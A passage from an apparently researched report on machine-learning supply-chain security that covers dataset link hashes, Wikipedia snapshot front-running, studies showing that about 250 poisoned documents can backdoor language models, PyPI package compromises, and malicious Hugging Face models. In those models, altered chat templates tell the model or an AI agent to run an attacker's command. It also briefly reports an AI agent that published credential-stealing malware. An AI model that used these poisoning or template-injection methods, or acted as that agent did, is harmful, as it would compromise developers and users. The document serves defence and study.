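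Carlini and colleagues report that LAION's hashes are SHA-256 values, but LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions that do not resist collisions. The older functions would not help someone who buys an expired domain, but they would let a website owner who planned ahead show LAION a harmless picture and later replace it with another that has the same hash.

The hashes also helped LAION find links to images of child sexual abuse. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford reported that LAION-5B contained such links, and LAION withdrew the dataset. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of these images. LAION compared the lists with its own hashes, and identified and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. The corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each as an address with a hash of the image file.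 People still use the dataset, and LAION's Hugging Face page for one part of it showed 1,781 downloads of the list in a month in spring 2026.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash would avoid most of the false alarms. It is a short value computed from what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same value or a similar one. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each image, and the one in the sample entry on Hugging Face is 16 hexadecimal digits long, or 64 bits. A common method shrinks the picture to a small greyscale square, measures its coarse patterns of light and dark, and records whether each of 64 patterns is stronger or weaker than the median. To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes and treats the pictures as a match if the count is small.

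This tolerance also makes perceptual hashes weak against an attacker. Suppose a program accepts up to 10 differing bits out of 64. About 184 billion of the 2⁶⁴ possible values then count as a match, so if values were spread evenly, one picture in 100 million would pass by chance. An attacker could find one by trying variations of his poisoned picture on an ordinary computer. He can find one much faster by calculating how each small change to the picture affects the hash and keeping the changes that bring it closer to the target.

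Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. They based this on earlier research into fooling such hashes, which they did not test on their own poisoned images. They listed more tolerant checks as a subject for future work. A perceptual hash would still stop an attacker who puts the same picture at 1,000 addresses, as the researchers did in their experiments. To pass the check, the attacker would have to adapt the picture separately to each of the 1,000 original images, and the changes might weaken the poison. This takes more work, but the attacker can do all of it before buying a domain.

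### Front-running poisoning: a bad edit just before the snapshot

Hashes protect a linked dataset if the curator computes them before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues also studied an attack that happens before the hashes are computed. Many text datasets include Wikipedia, and more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, came from its English edition. Wikipedia does not allow programs to crawl the live site and instead publishes snapshots, which for English start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures the page before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Checking the snapshot's hash or signature then confirms only that the file is the official one, which contains the bad edit.

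The attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, and the whole process takes nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the starting time, and the programs run at almost the same speed each time. If t₀ is the start of the snapshot and tᵢ the moment when a program copies article i, the attacker can use the previous snapshot to estimate

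tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev).

Wikipedia does not publish tᵢ,prev, the time at which its program copied article i for the previous snapshot, but anyone can estimate it from the public record of edits. The program copied the article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that is missing. Edits to a single article may be days apart, but the program copies articles in a fixed order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. The researchers' estimates for the previous snapshot were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next one were within another 30 minutes.

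An attacker could thus place an edit within about an hour of the copy. In 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, about 32% of the reversals took longer than an hour. To estimate how many articles an attacker could poison, Carlini and colleagues supposed that he makes each edit at the predicted time plus an adjustment a, and calculated

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ eᵢ(a) · (1 − pᵢ(a)).

Here D is the set of articles, and eᵢ(a) is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest time at which the program could have copied article i, and 0 otherwise. The probability that editors undo the edit before the latest such time is pᵢ(a). The edit must be early enough to be included in the snapshot but late enough that editors are unlikely to undo it first. With the best choice of a, the result was 6.5% of all articles.

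The estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing and includes only one attempt per article. But it does not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or the likelihood that moderators would block someone who vandalised thousands of pages. The researchers made no edits themselves because they considered it unethical to test the attack. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English, mainly because small editions take less time to copy and so their timing is easier to predict. The median was 8.2% and the highest value was 25.3%.

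The attack depends on knowing when Wikipedia will copy each article, so Wikipedia could defend against it by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random moment would be online for about a tenth of that period, and the snapshot would contain clean copies of roughly 90% of the targeted articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that survive to a fifth.

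Both defences depend on someone eventually noticing the edit. They do little when an article is rarely read, when its language has few moderators, or when an edit looks correct to a person but influences a model.

### The official guidance of 2025

In May 2025 security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint advice on protecting training data, which CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced. The document itself, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), names both attacks and calls them viable threats, citing the figures of $60 and 6.5%. Most of its remedies also come from the study:

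- Curators should publish a cryptographic hash for every item they link to, and users should check it during the download and discard whatever fails.
- Curators should regularly download the data again and examine anything that has changed. They should then remove it from the list or mark it for review.
- Publishers of snapshots should randomise the order of copying, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.
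- Users of raw web crawls should trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. Organisations that cannot vet such data should not use it for now.

Examining changed items, as the agencies advise, could save good images that a simple hash check would discard. If a curator confirmed that a website had only resized a picture, the curator could publish a new hash and users would keep the image. For CC-3M, however, this would mean examining 1.8 million pictures. The agencies do not say who would pay for that, how a curator would recognise a subtly poisoned image, or how many good images a strict check discards.

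The document also suggests adding more clean data, so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Results published five months later cast doubt on whether this works.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They ran every combination three times and added some extra training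 sets for the smaller models, for a total of 72 trained models.

Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appears in its input. They compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

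The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished chat models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data mixed in with them, so collecting a larger dataset, as the agencies suggest, looks like a poor defence. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor,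 at a rate that varied with how the researchers had inserted it.

Souly and colleagues did not establish that 250 documents would be enough for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for a more complicated backdoor planted before fine-tuning. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, which might well remove pages of gibberish.

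Still, if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, such as 250, Wikipedia's defences should be judged by how many edits they force him to attempt. Poisoning even a thousandth of its millions of articles would give him far more than 250 documents. If half of his edits survive until the snapshot, he needs about 500 attempts. If Wikipedia holds the snapshot back for a day and a tenth survive, he needs about 2,500, which gives moderators five times as many chances to notice him.

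## PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024: poisoned packages delivered over encrypted connections

LAION's users at first had no hashes to check their images against, but PyPI publishes a SHA-256 hash for every package file. It delivers the file and the hash over https, and pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, checks that they match. In December 2022 and December 2024, pip installed malicious code for people who had asked for well-known machine learning packages, even though these checks passed.

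### torchtriton: one name on two servers

PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which contain the developers' latest code, alongside its stable releases. In 2022 the nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own download server without registering its name on PyPI. In late December someone else registered the name there and uploaded a malicious package under it. PyTorch learned of this on 30 December and told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip since 25 December to remove it immediately. The problem did not affect the stable releases.

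This kind of attack is called dependency confusion because it targets a dependency, a package that another package needs. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal for changing how Python installers choose packages, explains that the attack is possible because two servers can use the same name for unrelated packages. When a user has set up several servers, pip combines their files into one list and removes those that don't suit the user's computer. It then picks the best match, usually the newest version, regardless of which server offers it. PyTorch wrote that PyPI "takes precedence" over other servers, but in Stufft's account no server has priority.

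The malicious package collected the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. It also read up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and the contents of the folder for SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It sent this data to the attacker, except for files of about 100 kilobytes or more, through encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up web addresses.

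Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads in the week to 1 January 2023. The number of victims may be lower, since the code ran only when a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator later denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. The victims could not confirm that, so they still had to replace their keys and passwords.

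The attacker had not broken into the network, PyPI or any of PyTorch's accounts. pip connected to the real PyPI, requested torchtriton and received the only package PyPI had under that name, so TLS worked as intended. The malicious file also matched PyPI's hash, because the hash was of that file. According to pip's documentation page *Secure installs*, this check protects against corrupted downloads but not against tampering.

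PyTorch renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to keep others from repeating the attack. This solved the problem for one package. Stufft proposed a general solution, in which pip would stop with an error if it found the same name on two servers, unless the servers or the projects had declared that the packages belonged together. The Python community accepted the proposal provisionally in 2023, on condition that PyPI, at least one other server and pip implemented it. That condition was never met, and the community rejected the proposal in 2026.

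Some newer installers avoid the problem by default. Astral's uv checks the user's servers in order and stops at the first one that has the package, as Astral's *Package indexes* explains. PyPI comes last unless the user changes the order, so a uv user who had added PyTorch's server would have received the real torchtriton. uv can also pool all the servers, an option Astral labels unsafe and describes as the closest to pip's behaviour.

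### Ultralytics: malicious code added during the build

Ultralytics is a company known for YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images. In December 2024, four releases of its Python package contained XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates the attack to 4–7 December and reports that users could download the malicious releases for more than 12 hours.

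Ultralytics builds its releases automatically with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's list of steps, called a workflow, on GitHub's machines. The workflow builds a package from the source code and uploads it to PyPI. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker tampered with the workflow's cache, which stores files to speed up later builds. This put malicious code into the package after the stage where a developer would review the source, much as the SolarWinds intruders had done.

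Investigators could work this out quickly because Ultralytics used trusted publishing, in which a project tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish its releases. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI lets it upload for a short time. The project no longer needs an API token, a long-lived password that lets a program upload files.

Trusted publishing also provides a record of where each file came from. Three weeks before the attack, PyPI had begun to accept attestations, which link a file's hash to the workflow that published it. Projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool create them by default, according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build both features. Their signatures use Sigstore and appear in its public log. PyPI (2024) checks each attestation at upload and rejects any it cannot verify.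 It made this rule after finding that many older PGP signatures on its site were impossible to verify.

The first two malicious releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, had valid attestations from Ultralytics' own workflow, so investigators could rule out an upload with a stolen token. The malicious code must have been in the source repository or been added during the build, and investigators later traced it to the cache.

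The other two, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an API token that the workflow could still access. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. These releases never went through the build, so removing the malicious code from it could not stop them, and Ultralytics also had to revoke the token.

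Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack seemed to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to the security company Socket, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits replied that the attestations were valid and blamed Ultralytics' build setup. PyPI agreed with Woodruff. The attestations for the first two releases correctly stated that the files came from Ultralytics' workflow. Jocher seems to have expected them to show that nobody had tampered with the build, and other people could easily make the same mistake.

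TLS and PyPI's hashes again worked as designed for all four releases, because PyPI had received the malicious files from an uploader it had authorised.

### LiteLLM: 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours

LiteLLM is a widely used package that connects programs to language models from different companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, and three days later they did the same to telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were the real projects, not lookalikes. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner. Willison (2026) noted that LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated builds, where the attackers probably stole the PyPI credentials. The malware ran during installation and collected passwords and keys. These could include tokens for other packages, which would let the attackers poison those packages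 too.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives numbers for the malicious LiteLLM releases that the earlier cases lack. PyPI received the first of 13 user reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after it. By then they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times.

PyPI used this figure to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which is about 1,700 times a minute, or 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The malicious versions account for 46% of these, consistent with PyPI's estimate of 40–50%. The estimate is rough because it relies on an average rate, and some of the downloads probably came from mirrors and scanners that never ran the code. Still, more than half of the installations seem to have avoided the malware because users requested an older version.

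### Lock files: an accepted and a refused installation

A lock file pins every package that an application needs, by listing the exact version and the hashes of its files. The developer keeps it with the application's code. pip can read hashes from a requirements file, where an entry looks like this one, adapted from its documentation:

```
FooProject == 1.2 \
  --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
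```

This value happens to be the SHA-256 hash of the word "hello", so the word can stand in for the package file. Suppose an attacker changes the first letter to a capital, which alters a single bit:

| File delivered | SHA-256 of the file | Hash in the lock file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba… | 2cf24dba… | pip installs it |
| Hello | 185f8db3… | 2cf24dba… | pip refuses it and stops |

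pip refuses the altered file even if the server sends the matching hash, 185f8db3…, along with it.

A lock file made before the attack would have kept out every malicious release described here. In the torchtriton case, the installation might still have succeeded, because pip, as Stufft describes, discards files with unknown hashes before it chooses between servers. It would have discarded the copy from PyPI and used PyTorch's.

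Recording only the version number would have been enough to avoid the poisoned Ultralytics and LiteLLM packages, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone. It protects less well against dependency confusion, because a version number does not identify a server. The command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, and PyPI warns that its output is not a lock file.

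pip applies the hash check strictly. If one package in the file has a hash, then all of them must, including the packages that those packages need, because an attacker could otherwise use one without a hash. Since version 26.2 developers can turn this rule off, for example to combine hashed packages with code from a local folder.

Like LAION's hashes, a lock file protects only against changes made after it is created. If a developer had created one for a PyTorch nightly build on 27 December 2022, it would have contained the malicious file's hash. Pinning also suits nightly builds poorly, because their users want new code every day. Other projects also have to update their lock files eventually, if only to get security fixes, and their developers then need another way to judge the new releases.

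### What trusted publishing and attestations would have stopped

Attestations can help with that decision by letting the developer compare the new release's origin with that of earlier ones. The table shows what this comparison and trusted publishing would each have done, assuming for trusted publishing that the project had also revoked all its API tokens.

| Malicious release | Trusted publishing without tokens | Comparison with earlier attestations |
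|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | No effect, since the attacker had registered the name | No earlier release on PyPI to compare |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | No effect, since the project's own workflow published them | Nothing suspicious |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Prevents the upload | Attestation missing |
| LiteLLM | Leaves no long-lived token to steal | No earlier attestations to compare |

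LiteLLM and telnyx adopted trusted publishing after the attacks. Trusted publishing might not have protected LiteLLM from a compromised scanner in its builds, because malicious code inside a workflow that is allowed to publish can use the workflow's short-lived permission. In May 2026, attackers hijacked such permissions and published malicious versions of packages from Mistral AI and others. SC Media reported that these versions had valid attestations, as the first two Ultralytics releases had.

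Most uploads to PyPI still have no attestation. In 2025, 17% of uploads included one, and trusted publishing accounted for more than 20% of uploaded files (PyPI, 2025). More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of that year. Adoption is higher among active projects. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found attestations on at least one release of 40% of the PyPI packages he sampled, but his sample favoured popular and frequently released packages. When PyPI launched attestations in November 2024, Sigstore put the share at just over 5% of the top 360 projects. The three attestation percentages measure different things, so they do not give a growth rate.

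Someone also has to check the attestations. *PEP 740*, the standard that introduced them, leaves open whether projects must upload them and whether installers such as pip should check them. A newer lock file format, pylock.toml, can record which repository and workflow published each file. Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard for the format, explains in snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that a developer reviewing an update to the lock file can see whether this information has changed or disappeared. Developers can automate the comparison, but they have to set that up themselves. pip has been able to install from these files since version 26.1, released in April 2026, though PyPA's *Announcement* calls the feature experimental.

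Santos-Grueiro tested how well an automatic comparison would work. pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of any earlier release. He applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17, including Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. A version of the rule that looked only at the previous release would have missed 8.3.46, because 8.3.45 had no attestation either. The rule flagged none of the four LiteLLM and telnyx releases.

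In 15 of the 17 cases, the attackers could have satisfied the rule by adding their own evidence. By his counts, the two exceptions are the Ultralytics releases. This is evidence in favor of PyPI's attestations, although two releases are a very small sample.

The rule also raises false alarms. Of 188 packages that had published evidence of origin with a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without it. LiteLLM often did so after adopting attestations, and the rule would have flagged 56 of its harmless releases within 90 days of the attack. A missing attestation is a good reason to look more closely at a release, but an installer that refused every release without one would annoy many users.

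Projects could avoid some of these attacks by no longer allowing uploads with tokens. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI noted that a project that publishes in the new way and has an unused token probably no longer needs that token and can revoke it. The registries for JavaScript and Rust let projects refuse all uploads that use tokens. Santos-Grueiro calculates that this setting would have blocked 20 of the 41 malicious releases. The other 21 came from attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account.

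### Waiting before installing a new release

After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI also recommended a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. uv supports this, and so does pip since version 26.1. A cooldown works even if the attacker's file has an attestation and matches the recorded hash, as long as someone discovers the problem before the waiting period ends.

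That usually happens quickly. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's collection stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict cooldown of one day would have kept out 36 of the 41, including all the LiteLLM and telnyx releases and the two Ultralytics releases he counted. Seven days would have kept out 40. torchtriton, which he did not include, took longer to discover. If the attacker uploaded it on 25 December, a three-day cooldown would not have protected someone who installed a nightly build on the 29th.

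The delay also applies to security fixes, which users may need the same day. PyPI therefore advises combining a cooldown with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

Cooldowns might also slow the discovery of malware if everyone used them, since PyPI learned about the LiteLLM attack from users' reports. Security researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages without waiting for users to install them, so the effect depends on how much malware they would find on their own. There is a little evidence from the telnyx attack, where reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but only 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, over an hour longer than for LiteLLM.

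## Malicious and impostor models on Hugging Face, 2025–2026: intact files from the wrong publisher

Attackers had to get into a real project's systems to poison the Ultralytics and LiteLLM packages. Publishing a malicious model takes less effort, because anyone can open an account on Hugging Face's hub and upload one. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious models from two accounts. The hub had counted 2,428 downloads of them by the next day.

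The word "victims" in the title is an overstatement, because Düzgün concedes in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The counter kept rising until Hugging Face disabled the models, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a count of 2,807 for 28 November.

All five models were in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. The hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. But the scan looked for hidden instructions and surplus data, and would have missed a backdoor in the weights. Protect AI, which scans the hub's models with other methods, had reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by May, according to The Next Web (2026). A suspicious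 file may not be malware, so the true number of malicious models is probably between five and 51,700.

### A dormant program and a changed chat template

A language model reads its input as one continuous text. Before each reply, a small program called a chat template converts the conversation into that form and marks who wrote each part. The model's publisher writes the template and distributes it with the weights. The template can also add text that never appears in the chat window, which publishers use to give the model standing instructions.

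In a GGUF file the template and the weights are stored together. The file begins with a table of where each block of weights starts and ends, and loading programs read those blocks and ignore everything else. A publisher can therefore include other data without changing how the model behaves. An account called Mir2k used both features:

1. On 22 November it created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected to appear soon.
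2. On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two working models, each with a Windows trojan in a part of the file that loading programs ignore. The templates were clean.
3. On 26 November it replaced both templates. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would start the trojan.

The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. Neither loading the model nor chatting with it started the trojan.

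The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model and aimed them at AI agents, which can run commands themselves. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already warned about poisoned templates in July 2025, and noted that an attacker can display a clean template on the hub's page while the downloaded file contains a different one. Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone planting a program first and switching the template days later.

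Virus scanners did not flag the five models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). File size may be one reason, since Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Mir2k's more popular model had nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

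### Why every hash matched

Nobody tampered with these files after their publisher uploaded them. The hub recorded the SHA-256 hash of each malicious file, and anyone who compared a download with that hash got a match. When Mir2k changed the templates, the hub recorded correct hashes for the new files too. TLS correctly confirmed that the files came from Hugging Face, and a signature from Mir2k would also have been valid.

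The hashes became useful once someone had identified the files as malicious. Düzgün published them so that people could find copies under other names. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, KIberblick requested the description of a timdedid model from Ollama's public library and found the SHA-256 value of one of the malicious files in it. The model's page showed 173 downloads. The matching hash let KIberblick establish that the copy was identical without having to download it. LAION had similarly found illegal images by comparing lists of hashes.

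### The latest version and an exact revision

Developers usually request a model on the hub by a name of the form Author/ModelName, which refers to whatever the publisher uploaded last. Model repositories use Git, which keeps every saved state of a set of files and computes an identifier for each state from its contents. A developer who pins a revision by its full identifier keeps getting that state, whatever the publisher uploads later. Pinning a branch such as "main" does not guarantee this, because the publisher can move the branch to a new state.

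The table shows what different users of Mir2k's models would have received.

| User's request | Hidden trojan in the file | Template that asks the user to start it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version, on 25 November | Yes | No |
| Latest version, on 27 November | Yes | Yes |
| Revision of 25 November, downloaded again on 27 November | Yes | No |
| Revision first chosen and pinned on 27 November | Yes | Yes |

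A user who had pinned the earlier revision would have avoided the template but still had the trojan on disk, where another program or a later command could start it. Removing the models from the hub did not delete the trojan from users' disks. A user who first pinned the model on the 27th would have pinned a revision that included the attack. Nobody has reported a harmless early version of timdedid's models, so pinning would probably not have helped their users at all.

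A user who had pinned the earlier file's hash would have seen on the 27th that the publisher had changed the file, and could have compared the two templates before accepting the new one. A waiting period like the ones for software packages would also have helped, but only if the user counted from the latest change. A three-day wait counted from the older model's first upload would have ended before Mir2k made that model malicious, four days after uploading it.

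A user who pins only a revision identifier still relies on the hub to return the right files, but a user who has recorded their SHA-256 values can check them without trusting the hub. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) listed the option to request a particular revision among the hub's defences, and concluded that these defences were incomplete or used by few people.

The files behind a repository's name can even change during a single download. Hugging Face's library for image generators, diffusers, used to send two requests when it loaded a model. It checked the settings from the first for code that the user had not approved, then loaded the model with the settings from the second. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that a publisher who changed the settings between the two requests could run code on the user's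 machine. The security company Zafran measured the gap between them at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could briefly publish malicious settings in a popular repository and then restore the old ones, and some downloads would check the old settings but load the malicious ones. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026. Users who pinned an exact revision should have been safe from this attack even before the fix, because both requests would have returned the same settings.

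### Taking over an abandoned name

The publisher behind a name can also change. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report for Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. An attacker can register the name, create a repository with the old model's name and wait for programs that still request it. Attackers could register LAION's expired domains in the same way.

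If the original model disappeared along with its account, users' programs fail until the attacker reuses the name. If the owner had first transferred the model to another account, for example after a company merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. When the attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the next download comes from the attacker, with no interruption to make users suspicious.

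Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues included models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them. They then removed the malicious code. They also found abandoned names in Kaggle's catalogue and in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, including popular ones.

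They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now searches its catalogue every day for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This protects Google's customers but not a developer whose own code contains an abandoned name.

Pinning works better here than it did against Mir2k. The attacker's new repository does not contain the old revision, so a program that requests it by its identifier stops with an error. If the attacker copied the original repository with its history, the program would get the original files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning for this reason. For sensitive uses, they also recommend keeping a scanned copy in the user's own storage, which also keeps the model available if its author deletes it.

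### Impostor copies of known models

An attacker who cannot get a known publisher's name can choose one that looks plausible. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, reported no known cases of this on Hugging Face, although it was common in package registries. The study also predicted that it would be harder to detect on Hugging Face, because honest publishers often release variants of models under slightly different names, whereas a small change to a package's name is suspicious.

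On 7 May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described one of many such cases, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which installed a program that steals passwords. A function in the script, named as if it verified a checksum, turned off certificate checking and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change that command without changing the repository, so even a user who had pinned the revision could not have known what the script would run.

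The fake reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two auto-generated patterns. People often take popularity as a sign that others have checked a model, but this attacker apparently used a program to fake it.

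A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted owners of servers with graphics processors. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). Most of the repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known family of Chinese models. The most popular one contained no model. It installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and deleted competing miners. Hugging Face had counted 28,412 downloads of it by 28 October, and its automatic scanners had found nothing.

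The attack required users to turn on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets the loading program run Python code from the model's repository. Some unusual models need it because the loading program has no built-in support for their design. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is a small sum for so many downloads, so most downloads may never have led to a working miner. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but within days the attacker had published 19 new repositories.

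Such fakes are also getting easier to make. In November the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published a fake Llama model that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had created it and sent the agent's own keys to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

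Signatures could expose impostors of known authors, but they wouldn't have helped with Mir2k's "uncensored" models, which someone has modified so that they no longer refuse requests. Such models usually come from strangers and have no official version to compare them with. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the hub in July, and all five models that Düzgün found were advertised this way.

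### File formats that can run code

Mir2k needed the user's help to start the trojan because opening a GGUF file does not run code from it. Opening a file in an older format, such as pickle, can run code. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of those instructions can call any function on the computer. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers have used pickle files on Hugging Face to install remote-control programs.

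safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed for weights, removes this possibility by storing only numbers and a table that describes them. The loading program has nothing to execute. It also refuses a file if the blocks of weights do not fill it exactly, which rules out Mir2k's hiding place. The chat template of a safetensors model is in a separate file, however, so an attacker can poison it in the same way, and a signature that covers only the weights would not detect the change.

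To run a model, the loading program needs the model's design as well as its weights, and it gets the design from its own library or from the repository. Some formats therefore describe the whole model as data instead of code and are advertised as safe for that reason. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined such formats and loading settings, including the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular framework. It reported six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a prepared model run any code the attacker wanted. A model's description has to name the functions that rebuild it, so an attacker can name a dangerous function instead of putting code in the file. The paper concluded that the file format cannot guarantee safe loading. In its survey, practitioners tended to trust settings with reassuring names.

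The settings files that accompany the weights can cause the same problem. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026 in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. An attacker could put a malicious entry in a model's configuration file, and an ordinary loading command would run the attacker's code even if the user had turned `trust_remote_code` off. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the attack did not involve the weights.

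safetensors is still a real improvement. It closes the simplest route, and the flaws in Keras and Transformers were mistakes that developers can fix, whereas running code is part of how pickle works. But users who see the safetensors label should apply it to the weights and not to everything else in the repository.

### Does the security of the channel matter?

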